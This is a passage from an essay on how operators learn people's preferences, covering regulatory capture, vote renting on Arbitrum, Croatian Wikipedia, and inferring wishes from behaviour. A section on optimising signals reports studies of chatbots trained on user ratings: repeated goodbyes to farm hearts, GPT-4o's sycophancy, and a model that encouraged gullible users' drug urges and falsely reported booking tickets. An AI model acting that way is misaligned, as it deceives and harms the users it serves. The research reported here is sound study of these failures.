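One explanation is that businesses send more useful comments. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes research by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters on 90 Environmental Protection Agency proceedings about toxic substances. Regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments, which the agency had to answer for its rules to survive a court challenge. The firms also dominated informal meetings with officials. An agency can therefore judge every comment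 on its merits and still favour those who can afford engineers and lawyers.

Businesses also seem to have an advantage after an agency finishes its draft. The White House's budget office reviews major regulations, and lobbyists can try to change them during that review. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that were reviewed this way. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

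Politicians may add to this advantage. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* found that lobbying coalitions did better when they won support from more members of Congress, but that legislators disproportionately sided with private interests. Public interest groups, which ran most of the mass comment campaigns, got less of this support.

Other groups can still have influence. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A small charity may therefore gain more by recruiting a union and a group of doctors than by collecting another 10,000 signatures.

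These studies provide good evidence that business has more influence than other groups, but not that it has captured the agencies. Establishing capture would require showing that the changes harmed the public. A company that corrects an error in an agency's cost estimate has influenced the rule and may also have improved it.

### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

Volunteers write and run Wikipedia, and each language edition makes most of its own rules. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. From 2017 to 2020, its article on Jasenovac, a concentration and extermination camp run by Croatia's wartime fascist regime, described it as a "collection and labor camp". The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, called the takeover "project capture" in a 2021 assessment.

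The Foundation partly blamed the decision to have separate editions for Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian, which are closely related. But nobody captured the Serbian edition, which started in the same month as the Croatian one and had about as many readers. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), Kharazian, Starbird and Hill interviewed 15 people, including five Croatian and four Serbian editors, to find out why.

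Serbian and Croatian Wikipedia chose their leaders differently early on. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled giving administrator powers to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and the power to appoint administrators to anyone who stayed for two months. On Croatian Wikipedia, one man was for a time practically the only active editor who could appoint administrators, and people rose through friendship with his group.

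A second leader arranged for allies to become administrators and gain access to the technical data that reveals fake accounts. One of these allies later fabricated such data to try to clear himself. The group made decisions in private chats on Discord and Telegram, presented a united front in public, and used fake accounts to rig administrator elections. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) quotes an editor who said that the lead administrator had an "army of socks", meaning fake accounts.

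Serbian Wikipedia made this harder by limiting votes for administrators to editors who had been active for at least three months and had made enough recent edits. It also had rules for removing administrators and limits on when they could block other editors. Croatian Wikipedia had neither, and one administrator there blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech.

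Openness brought in people who disagreed. A Serbian editor described an even split between liberals and right-wingers, which made it harder for either side to take over. Kharazian and colleagues also credit Wikimedia Serbia, a formal local organisation that attracted outside attention and encouraged clear rules. Many Croatian editors, by contrast, left.

Two editions and 15 interviews are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Serbian also has more native speakers than Croatian, about 7.3 million compared with 4.9 million, which gave its edition more potential volunteers. Kharazian and colleagues still make a strong case that the Croatian edition was captured. Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and reliable sources had already defined the edition's purpose, its articles moved far from those rules, and the private coordination and faked evidence make an innocent explanation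 hard to believe.

### Renting votes on Arbitrum

Some online communities allocate votes by token rather than by person. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, lets holders of its ARB token vote on its spending and software. Each token carries one vote, which its owner can lend to a delegate. People have therefore always been able to gain influence over Arbitrum by buying tokens, but renting votes is much cheaper.

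In spring 2025, 12 candidates stood for three seats on a committee to oversee Arbitrum's new operating company. The Arbitrum Foundation's *DAO Discussion* (2025) reports that a buyer paid about $10,000 for 19.3 million votes, all for one candidate, Joseph Schiarizzi. The seller was LobbyFi, a service that rents out votes on behalf of token holders. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million. Schiarizzi said he had not asked for the votes, and he disclosed what the buyer had told him.

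Schiarizzi came fourth with 26.3 million votes, according to Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo*. The last of the three winners had 40.7 million. Without the purchased votes, he would have had about 7 million and come sixth. The 14.4 million votes he still needed would have cost only about $7,500 at the same price, if anyone had been selling them. Some delegates had switched to other candidates in response to the purchase, so the gap might otherwise have been smaller.

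Voters cast about 205 million votes. Dune's *Arbitrum DAO* reports that delegates held about 320 million votes that March, which suggests that roughly 64% of delegated votes were cast. The rented votes made up 9% of the votes cast, and one participant traced 98% of LobbyFi's votes to a single account.

Prices had been much lower before. An earlier buyer got about 20.1 million votes on a different proposal for 0.0652 ether (Ethereum's currency), about $130 at the exchange rate the Foundation used. In *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, Colebrander and Nave report that LobbyFi generally charges 1% of what a decision is worth to whoever benefits from it. It charged nearly 8% of a seat's value for the committee election.

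Renting also lets someone vote without bearing the loss if the tokens fall in value. Suppose a proposal would pay someone $100,000 but reduce the value of the 19.3 million tokens by 5%, or $325,000. The tokens' owner would vote against it, even if the payment went to them. Someone who rented the votes for $10,000 to get the payment would vote for it and make $90,000.

Many delegates opposed a ban because they thought it would only drive sales into private chats. They pointed out that LobbyFi's sales are public, so other voters can respond. Voters did so again in late 2025, after blockful, a company that studies the security of voting systems, paid 1.4 ether for votes in an election to Arbitrum's Security Council. Nine of the council's 12 members can together make emergency changes to the software. In *Governance Security*, blockful called the purchase a stress test and promised to resign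 if it won. Delegates who had held back their votes then pushed blockful out of the winning places.

Entropy, another participant, accused blockful of creating the danger it wanted to be paid to study. blockful replied that it had warned the Foundation months earlier and had failed to get a grant. Both have a point. The episode also showed that Arbitrum relied heavily on a few large delegates to notice a purchase and react in time. If they had not reacted, or had sided with the buyer, publicity would have achieved little.

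Concentrated ownership is a larger risk than rented votes. blockful estimated that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance held more than 800 million ARB, two and a half times as many as all the delegates had in March. LobbyFi itself has power over the agenda, because its staff choose which votes to put up for sale and can vote against proposals they consider harmful.

Insiders can do well in such elections even without buying votes. Two of the three winners in spring 2025 came from the Arbitrum Foundation and Offchain Labs, the company that developed the network. In *OpCo*, a forum discussion of the election, one delegate argued that neither organisation should have a direct representative on the committee, since both already had immense informal power. krst, Sinkas and Manugotsuka, who vote on behalf of the research group L2BEAT, supported both candidates because they thought these organisations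 were well placed to make strategic decisions. Voters knew where the candidates worked, so the result does not prove capture. But a committee full of insiders may be slow to criticise its members' employers.

A participant in *DAO Discussion* suggested capping the votes that could go to one candidate, for example at 10 million, and passing any excess to the voter's other choices. This is a poor solution when voters can have as many accounts as they like, because a buyer could avoid a per-voter cap by splitting tokens among several accounts. If the cap instead applied to each candidate's total, at least five candidates would have tied for the three seats.

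### The EU's AI code and standards

The EU's AI Act lets companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, show that they comply with the law by following a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code in 2024 and 2025, and nearly 1,000 participants could contribute. The companies also had separate workshops with those experts.

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that these workshops gave the companies privileged access. The European Commission had explained that it invited the companies because the code was mainly addressed to them. That is a good reason to ask companies what they can carry out, but it doesn't justify leaving their requests off the public record.

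Access alone does not prove capture. The third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks companies had to assess to a list of risks they might consider, which critics saw as a concession to industry. To show that companies caused this change, the critics would need to know what the companies asked for and how the drafters decided. Meta refused to sign the final code in July 2025, saying it went far beyond the Act. Its refusal suggests that companies did not get everything they wanted, but they may still have got much of it.

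European standards bodies are also writing technical standards for the Act. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory found that just over half of the 143 members of the committee responsible represented companies or consultancies. Standards take years of meetings, so a charity with one specialist may have to drop out long before a large company does. Supporters of this system say the work needs technical experts, many of whom work in industry. The operator could pay for independent experts to attend until the work is finished, which would cost little compared with what the standards will cost or save the companies.

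### When the operator controls the channel

An operator can control a channel on its own because it writes the questions, picks the method and decides what to adopt. Facebook wrote the proposal to abolish user votes and set the turnout threshold that let the proposal go ahead. OpenAI decided which findings from its survey should change its rules.

Cohen and Suzor (2024) warn in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that companies may exclude contentious subjects, intentionally or not, and offer only choices that don't threaten their business. For example, a company might ask how polite its chatbot should be but not whether to release it. Even perfectly representative participants who answer honestly cannot correct this, because the company never asked them about the release.

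The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, made a similar complaint about two projects from 2023. It said that OpenAI's grants for experiments in public input looked like market research, because OpenAI kept all the power to decide. It objected that the principles Anthropic collected from the public affected only part of its model's training. It also argued that statements among those principles, such as "AI should be more convenient", showed that the organisers had not given participants enough information. That criticism is fair, but poorly informed answers also give a company a reason not to adopt every result.

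Weak participation is not always deliberate. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 people, nine of whom worked at AI companies. They found that public participation gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect. Interviewees described it as expensive and scattered across teams, and some worried about exploiting participants. It was also hard to know whom to consult about a technology with so many possible uses. The interviews ran from September 2022 to January 2023, before the best-known participation experiments, and cannot show how common these problems are today.

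Companies have a reasonable case for keeping the final decision. OpenAI argues that nobody can keep in mind everything a model might do, how training works and what effects a change would have, so specialists from many departments need to review its rules. A company also has legal responsibilities that survey participants do not, and it may know about security risks it cannot make public. As the earlier examples showed, the people who take part may not represent the people affected.

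These arguments justify letting a company reject a proposal, but not letting it choose all the questions, run the survey and decide what to publish. An independent body could do those three things while the company kept a veto. The company could still refuse a dangerous change, but it could not hide that people had asked for it.

A company that promises only to listen can reject advice without capturing the process. If it claims that the public shapes its rules, outsiders can test that claim. Suppose independent reviewers who don't know what the company decided judge 80 public proposals to be sound, and 40 of these would cost the company money. If it adopts 30 of the 40 proposals that cost it nothing but only four of the others, its own interests are probably influencing the results. Cost can be a good reason to reject a proposal, so the company should have a chance to explain the 36 refusals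 before anyone accuses it of capture.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

**Supermajorities.** If changing a rule takes two thirds of the votes, a group with 51% cannot rewrite it, but a group with 34% can protect any rule it has won. Supermajorities are therefore most useful for rules about who may vote and how to appoint and remove officials, which a temporary majority could use to make itself permanent. Other rules should be easier to change. These matters are best settled early, before anyone knows who will benefit.

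**Random panels.** Lobbyists cannot cultivate the members of a random panel years in advance, because nobody knows who will serve. Larger panels are also harder for a minority to control. If 30% of the people in a pool belong to an organised group, the group has about a 4% chance of getting a majority on a panel of 12, but less than one chance in 10,000 on a panel of 100. But as with citizens' assemblies, the people who volunteer may differ from those invited. If 10% of those invited belong to the group and are five times as likely as the others to accept, group members will make up 36% of the volunteers. Whoever chooses the question and the expert witnesses can also steer the panel, so its members should be able to change the question and call their own witnesses.

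**Rotation.** Fixed terms would have made it harder for one group to run Croatian Wikipedia for a decade. But they achieve little if departing officials choose their successors. Fixed terms can also shift power to permanent staff and lobbyists, who understand the process better than newcomers. Replacing a third of a committee each year limits how long anyone stays while keeping some experienced members.

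When a rule has an expiry date, its supporters must defend it again to keep it. This can end favours to industry that nobody would otherwise have had time to challenge, but it also gives organised groups repeated chances to remove rules that protect the public. A rule with a 90% chance of surviving each renewal has only a 59% chance of surviving five. Expiry dates therefore suit special powers and exemptions better than basic protections.

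**Funded opposition.** In the example of the ten firms, an operator could collect 20 cents from each of the million people to fund a $200,000 campaign against the rule. Many US states similarly fund consumer advocates to challenge electricity companies' requests for higher prices. Whoever pays the advocate may choose a harmless one or cut its budget after an embarrassing loss to it. Several years of guaranteed funding and a selection panel that the operator does not appoint would reduce this risk.

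**Published reasons.** If an operator has to explain each rejection, outsiders can check whether it treats similar proposals alike. An operator can give a vague reason such as "not feasible at this time", so it should also state what evidence would change its decision. A duty to answer every point can favour firms that send hundreds of pages, as it seems to have done at the Environmental Protection Agency, so operators should answer each argument only once. They should also explain the changes they adopt and say who asked for them, because favours to special interests are more likely to be among the accepted proposals than the rejected ones.

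All six safeguards need someone to enforce them, and a group that has captured a process may control enforcement too. Editors had complained about Croatian Wikipedia's administrators for years before volunteers from the wider Wikipedia community banned the group's leader from every edition in November 2020. An operator should therefore give an outside body the power to remove officials and order new elections. A group could try to capture that body too, so it should not also write the rules or choose the new officials.

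## Deciding when to infer preferences from behaviour instead

When surveys go unanswered and comment periods fill with form letters, an operator can instead infer what people want from what they do. This reaches many more people, but it has its own gaps in coverage, people can game it too, and it gives the operator more control. It also makes people's wishes much harder to interpret, because opposite wishes can lead to the same action.

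### Who appears in the logs

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, searched 40,000 chat sessions with an AI assistant from the Chinese company Tencent for signs that users were unhappy. Users pressed the dislike button 65 times, but they repeated 10,337 questions, about 159 for each press, and rephrased another 4,773.

Someone may ask for a poem twice because the first was bad, or because she liked it and wants another. Hong and colleagues used software to find similarly worded messages and a language model to check them, but this method gave them no way to ask users why they had repeated a request. They accept that such signals are ambiguous, and note that people may share an answer because they admire it or because they want to complain about it. The logs also came only from users who had agreed to let Tencent study them.

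Behaviour logs give more weight to people who are more active. Suppose 10% of an app's users produce 60% of its sessions and accept a new feature 90% of the time, while everyone else accepts it 40% of the time. The acceptance rate is 70% across sessions (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40%) but 45% across people (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40%). On average, a heavy user has 13.5 times as much influence on the session figure as a light user.

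The per-session figure is the right one for predicting how often people will use the feature, and so what it will cost to run. The per-person figure is a better guide to whether most users would want it on by default. A company that reports only "70% acceptance" has chosen one of these figures without saying which.

Both acceptance rates exclude people who have left the app. If the feature annoys half of the light users so much that they quit, acceptance rises to 77.5% by session and 49% by person, even though nobody likes the feature any better and the app has lost 45% of its users. An operator should therefore publish the number of people who left next to any acceptance rate, and ask a random sample of them why they left. The operator can learn even less from logs about people who never signed up.

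### Clicks made to steer a feed

People who know that a system learns from their behaviour may change how they behave. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, asked 100 American users of the video app TikTok whether they did anything to influence what it showed them, and nearly 60% said yes. Some finished videos they didn't enjoy so that the app would show them more on the same subject. The sample was small and came from a paid survey site.

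Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* by building a music player and recruiting 750 people to use it. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others heard only that the study was about people's musical tastes. After a warm-up, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm mainly tracked likes and dislikes, others that it tracked listening time, and the rest nothing about what it tracked. The player worked the same way for everyone.

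Participants who thought that likes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those who thought that listening time mattered. Expecting recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more ratings on average and to skip more songs within a few seconds. Some participants may have been trying to please the researchers, but that doesn't easily explain why people told about listening time gave fewer ratings than people told nothing, since neither set of instructions mentioned ratings.

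About 47% of participants also described steering real services. One participant hated a song but gave it a thumbs-up because he liked the band and wanted to hear similar music. The 47% figure is less reliable, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the written answers and its classifications varied a lot.

This differs from the tactical voting that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem describes, because the listener isn't competing with other voters. He wants the system to infer his preferences correctly but expects it to draw crude conclusions from an honest answer. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese social media and called such actions "intentional implicit feedback". People used them especially to get more varied and relevant posts. Once users do this, a platform that tracks their behaviour is in effect asking them what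 they want, and they can answer only by clicking or skipping.

Steering can burden minorities more than others. Haupt and colleagues model a service that decides what a new user likes from her first choices. Suppose she loves folk music and, like nearly everyone, also enjoys pop hits. If she plays the hits, the service may classify her as a typical pop fan and stop offering folk, so she skips songs she would have enjoyed. If most folk fans do the same, one who plays the hits looks even less like a folk fan, so each person who steers gives the others more reason to steer too. The service could solve this by promising to ignore some behaviour, such as playing songs that almost everybody likes, but it would then have less information for recommendations.

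Behavioural data can also be bought or faked. In 2019 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, spent €300 on about 54,000 false comments, likes, views and followers on four social networks. About four fifths were still online four weeks later. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using automated accounts to play his songs billions of times and collect more than $10 million in royalties. They said he had spread the plays over thousands of songs so that no single song would look suspicious.

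Behaviour is hard to fake only if it takes money, time or effort. A click takes almost none of these, while a purchase takes money and a daily commute can take an hour. An operator can make faking harder by relying on more demanding actions, but this also gives more weight to people with money or time.

### Who chooses the signal

Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour has to decide which actions count and how much. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter, now called X, was ranking posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent looking at a post. In the code that Twitter published that spring, a reply counted as much as 27 likes. If 100 readers would give one post ten likes and no replies, and another post two likes and one angry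 reply, the first scores 10 and the second 29. With equal weights, the first would score 10 and the second only 3. The users' behaviour is the same either way, so whoever sets the weights decides which post they are taken to prefer.

The range of signals that can be used to infer preferences is also growing. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and, through webcams, eye movements while paid volunteers compared chatbot answers. A model using this data correctly predicted the preferred answer 64% of the time, compared with 55% for models using only the text. The 64% is probably a little high, because the researchers chose which measurements to use based on all their data, including the comparisons they tested on. The volunteers had agreed to be recorded, but few people would think of a mouse movement as stating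 a preference, so an operator could collect such data without users realising that it revealed their preferences.

Outsiders can check a vote more easily than an inference from behaviour. After Facebook's December 2012 ballot, the number of voters who had objected was public, even though the company adopted the changes anyway. If Facebook had relied on behaviour instead, it could have reported that a billion people were still logging in, and users could not have checked the figure because only Facebook had the logs.

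An operator can reduce this advantage by publishing which signals it uses, how it weights them and when it changes either. It can also give independent researchers enough data to recalculate its results. However, publishing the weights also helps people who want to game them. It may be reasonable to keep the details of fraud detection secret, but not the fact that a reply counts 27 times as much as a like.

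### Why choices do not reveal wants

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on choices alone. If a shopper buys apples when she could have bought pears for the same money, she has revealed that she prefers apples. Instead of guessing what was in her mind, economists needed only to assume that her choices were consistent, so that she would not pick pears another day when the same apples were on offer.

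The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised several objections to this approach. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he argued that people often follow a rule because everyone is better off if they all follow it. A fisherman may stay ashore in the spawning season because the local crews have agreed to, although he would earn more by going out. Anyone who inferred his preferences from his behaviour would wrongly conclude that he did not want to fish.

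In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. A person acts from sympathy when someone else's suffering upsets her and stopping it makes her feel better too. She acts from commitment when she tries to stop the suffering because she thinks it is wrong, even though acting leaves her worse off. Choices made from commitment are a poor guide to what would benefit the person making them.

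Sen also attacked the assumption of consistency. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he described a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl out of politeness but would take one if there were two. Her choices seem inconsistent, because she picks nothing over an apple in one case and reverses that choice in the other. She is behaving sensibly, but an observer can't understand why without knowing about manners, which the record of her choices doesn't include. A company that removes options from a menu and then studies what people pick can misread their preferences in the same way.

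Samuelson's defenders can solve this for the dinner guest by describing the options more fully, since "the last apple" is a different option from "one of two apples". But the observer must already know which differences matter to her, and the easiest way to find out is to ask her.

A deeper problem is that people make mistakes, so their behaviour doesn't always show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents their goals, and a planner *p*, which turns those goals into behaviour and contains all of the person's skills, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and so can't tell from a chess player's loss whether he tried to win and played badly or tried to lose and played well.

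They prove that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. At least three explanations are always available:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour whatever the goal.
- The person wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite, and always picks the worst action for her purpose.

If the driver on the river road is good at getting what he wants, watching him in other places could show whether he loves the view or hates the traffic lights. But if an observer doesn't know what kinds of mistakes people make, more watching doesn't help, because the proof holds even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation.

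When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and find that this doesn't help either. If a program describes someone pursuing a goal with ordinary human failings, putting a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner gives a program of almost the same length that describes someone with the opposite goal who behaves identically. The three explanations above are among the shortest because they leave out human error, which is complicated to describe. This part of the argument relies on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, and nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely.

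People nevertheless work out one another's wishes every day, because they share assumptions, such as that a chess player usually wants to win. The proof shows that such assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour itself. Asking people what they want also requires an assumption, because answering a question is behaviour too. It requires assuming that people usually mean what they say, which is often easier to defend than assuming that they usually act as they would wish to.

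Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier reported in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006) that members of American gyms on monthly contracts of more than $70 went about four times a month. They paid over $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Their low attendance suggests that they didn't want to exercise, although signing the contract suggests that they did. They may have overestimated their willpower, or hoped that the contract would push them to go. A gym that wanted to help its members would need to know which, because members who overestimated their willpower need a cheaper pass, while those who hoped for a push may need a reminder.

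### Engagement and stated wishes

Social media companies have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Someone who reads an infuriating post for two minutes may want more posts like it or may wish she had never seen it. Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and, through a browser extension each user installed, collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown them. They also collected the ten latest posts from accounts each user followed. Participants then saw all of these posts in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

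They rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random post from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random recent post about 52% of the time. For political posts, the algorithm's choices scored 0.18 standard deviations lower, which brings that figure down to about 45%. These political posts also contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

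Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. By that measure users preferred the algorithm's selection, although they didn't want the political posts it picked. The study doesn't show that ranking by engagement generally gives people what they dislike. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and each judged only about 20 posts.

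The researchers then simulated a feed of each user's ten highest-rated posts. It contained less anger and less partisan content, but nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. People apparently wanted less abuse of their own side and fewer posts from the other side. An operator that wants its users to hear opposing views can't rely on either clicks or stated wishes.

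### When a signal becomes a target

Once the operator trains a system to increase a signal instead of only measuring it, the signal can stop reflecting what people want, whether it comes from votes and ratings or from behaviour.

Meta tested this with the heart that users of its chatbot can attach to a message. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of messages got one. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and checked it on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to attract hearts. The predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the differences in real users' reactions. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to come back the following week.

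The team then trained three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much weight hearts had next to helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the results were:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

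Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. The 28% rise in hearts was also small in absolute terms, at about 28 more per 100,000 messages.

Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes several times in a row to a user who was still writing. It also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The reward model did increase hearts, but they had been a useful sign of a good conversation only while nobody was trying to produce them.

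OpenAI had made a similar mistake with more serious effects. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which the chatbot praised absurd business ideas and supported a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it explained that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new signal had probably weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

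OpenAI's routine tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the numbers, a decision it later called wrong. People exposed the problem by explaining in their own words what was wrong.

The aftermath shows how hard such preferences are to interpret. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that it brought the old model back for paying customers. In early 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because only paying customers could choose the model, and they had to change a setting to do so. The protests showed that some people cared a great deal, but not how many. We can't tell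 from either whether a model that people love is good for them, which is the question the flattery had raised.

A system trained on ratings can even learn to treat a few users badly while serving the rest well. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users asked for advice about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs again. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a gullible minority rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their urges, while still giving the others good advice. In another test, the model told users it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed, because they could not see the error and rated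 good news more highly.

An operator that looked only at averages would miss the manipulation, since 98% of users were getting good advice. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language often missed it as well. Adding safety examples to the training helped only a little, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation. No user had tried to poison the ratings. But the users were simulated, and the researchers had written clues about gullibility into their descriptions, so gullible users were probably easier to recognise than they would be among real people.

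### The case for each

Inferring preferences from behaviour works best when people make the same choice often, quickly find out whether it was a good one, have real alternatives and mainly affect themselves by choosing. Choosing a route to work meets these conditions. A driver who picks a slow road knows within the hour and can take another tomorrow. She could not easily say how many extra minutes she would drive to avoid a steep hill, but a thousand trips can provide a good estimate. Asking would cost more, reach fewer people and probably produce worse answers. To fake her preferences, she would have to take routes she likes less for weeks.

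Speed limits are an example of the last condition failing. American traffic engineers have traditionally set limits near the speed that 85% of drivers stay below, on the theory that most drivers choose a sensible speed. This inference leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and parents who no longer let their children cross the road. It also lets drivers raise the limit by breaking it. And a driver who goes 40 miles an hour to work may still want a limit of 30, because she would gladly slow down if everyone else had to. The 2023 revision of the federal manual put more emphasis on other considerations, such as who else uses the road.

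Asking is better for decisions like this one, because people can give reasons, object to every option and think again before they answer. But Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people have several layers of preferences, from passing urges to lasting values, and that both choosing and answering questions can change them. In one experiment, people liked a medical treatment more when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the numbers meant the same thing. The wording of a question can therefore distort answers, much as screen layout distorts clicks. An operator can at least publish the question so that others can criticise it.

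| Decision | Where to start | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two page layouts is easier to use | Behaviour | Why some people gave up |
| How much capacity a new bus route needs | Behaviour in a trial | People who could not use the trial |
| What to show in someone's feed | Both | Whether she is glad afterwards |
| What a chatbot may say about politics | Asking a random sample | How people react to the answers |
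| Whether a refusal of benefits was wrong | Appeals and random review | Mistakes that nobody reported |
| Whether a company may use someone's voice or photos | Asking that person | That she understood the request |

Behaviour has the smallest role in the last row because, as with the fisherman's mooring, predicting consent is not the same as getting it.

### Using both

The easiest way to combine the two is to use behaviour to decide where to ask. Tencent could pick 200 of the 10,337 repeated questions at random and immediately ask each user why they had repeated the question. If nearly all of them replied and 60 said the first answer was wrong, the estimated share of repeats that followed a wrong answer would be 30%, give or take about six points. That would mean roughly 2,400 to 3,800 wrong answers among the repeats, an estimate that Tencent could not make from the repeats alone.

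People sometimes give feedback without being asked, as when a user corrects a chatbot by typing "no, I meant the 2019 figures". Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 real conversations with chatbots and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback of this kind. They also warned against rewarding whatever people praise, because some users praised a chatbot for breaking its safety rules. Training a model on the content of users' complaints improved its answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

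Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such feedback is more useful than it looks. They planted an error in each of 2,000 answers and asked a model to improve them. The model fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it. In real conversations, the same model addressed users' complaints 70% of the time without seeing them and 89% when it saw them. This second result is weaker evidence because an answer counted as a success if it did what the user had asked, which favours a model that has seen the request. Human checkers also often disagreed with the software that scored these answers.

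Their most useful finding is that language models, which developers often use as judges, often fail to favour the better answer. When only the version written with feedback had fixed a problem in a real conversation, the judge chose it 34% to 54% of the time. Hong and colleagues similarly found that the most accurate of 26 general-purpose models recognised 89% of the answers that users had liked but only 61.5% of those they had not. A developer that replaces its users' complaints with a model's ratings will therefore miss many of the failures that users notice.

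An operator can also ask a random sample of users what they want and train a model to predict their answers from their behaviour. The operator then treats clicks as evidence of what users say they want, rather than as the goal. It should repeat the survey regularly, because behaviour may stop predicting the answers once the system starts acting on the predictions, as happened with Meta's hearts. It should keep at least one survey question out of training, so that it has a measure that the system hasn't been optimised to raise. It should also report results for small groups separately, since Williams and colleagues' model harmed only 2% of its users.

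Users need a way to correct what the operator infers about them. A service can list the interests it has assigned to someone and let her delete them, or offer a private mode in which it learns nothing. In Haupt and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 100 respondents said that with a private mode they would watch things they now avoid, or explore more widely. Their current viewing therefore shows only some of what interests them.

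Sometimes what users do and what they say they want will still disagree. They may say they want fewer angry posts but keep reading every one. If the choice mainly affects the user, the operator can follow what she says and let her change the setting whenever she likes. If it affects other people, as a speed limit does, neither her behaviour nor her stated preference should settle it alone. The operator should decide which measure will count before it sees the results, and publish that decision. Otherwise, a company that earns more when users stay longer will easily convince itself that their clicks show what they want.

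## Auditing a channel: a worked example

This section uses an invented case. An AI assistant has 100 million users, and its operator is considering making it suggest a licensed financial adviser whenever someone asks how to invest. The operator holds an open vote in the app, and 62% of the 400,000 accounts that take part say yes. It also asks a panel of 1,000 users picked by lottery, and 44% say yes, give or take 3 points. The marketing team wants to announce that users have chosen the new rule.

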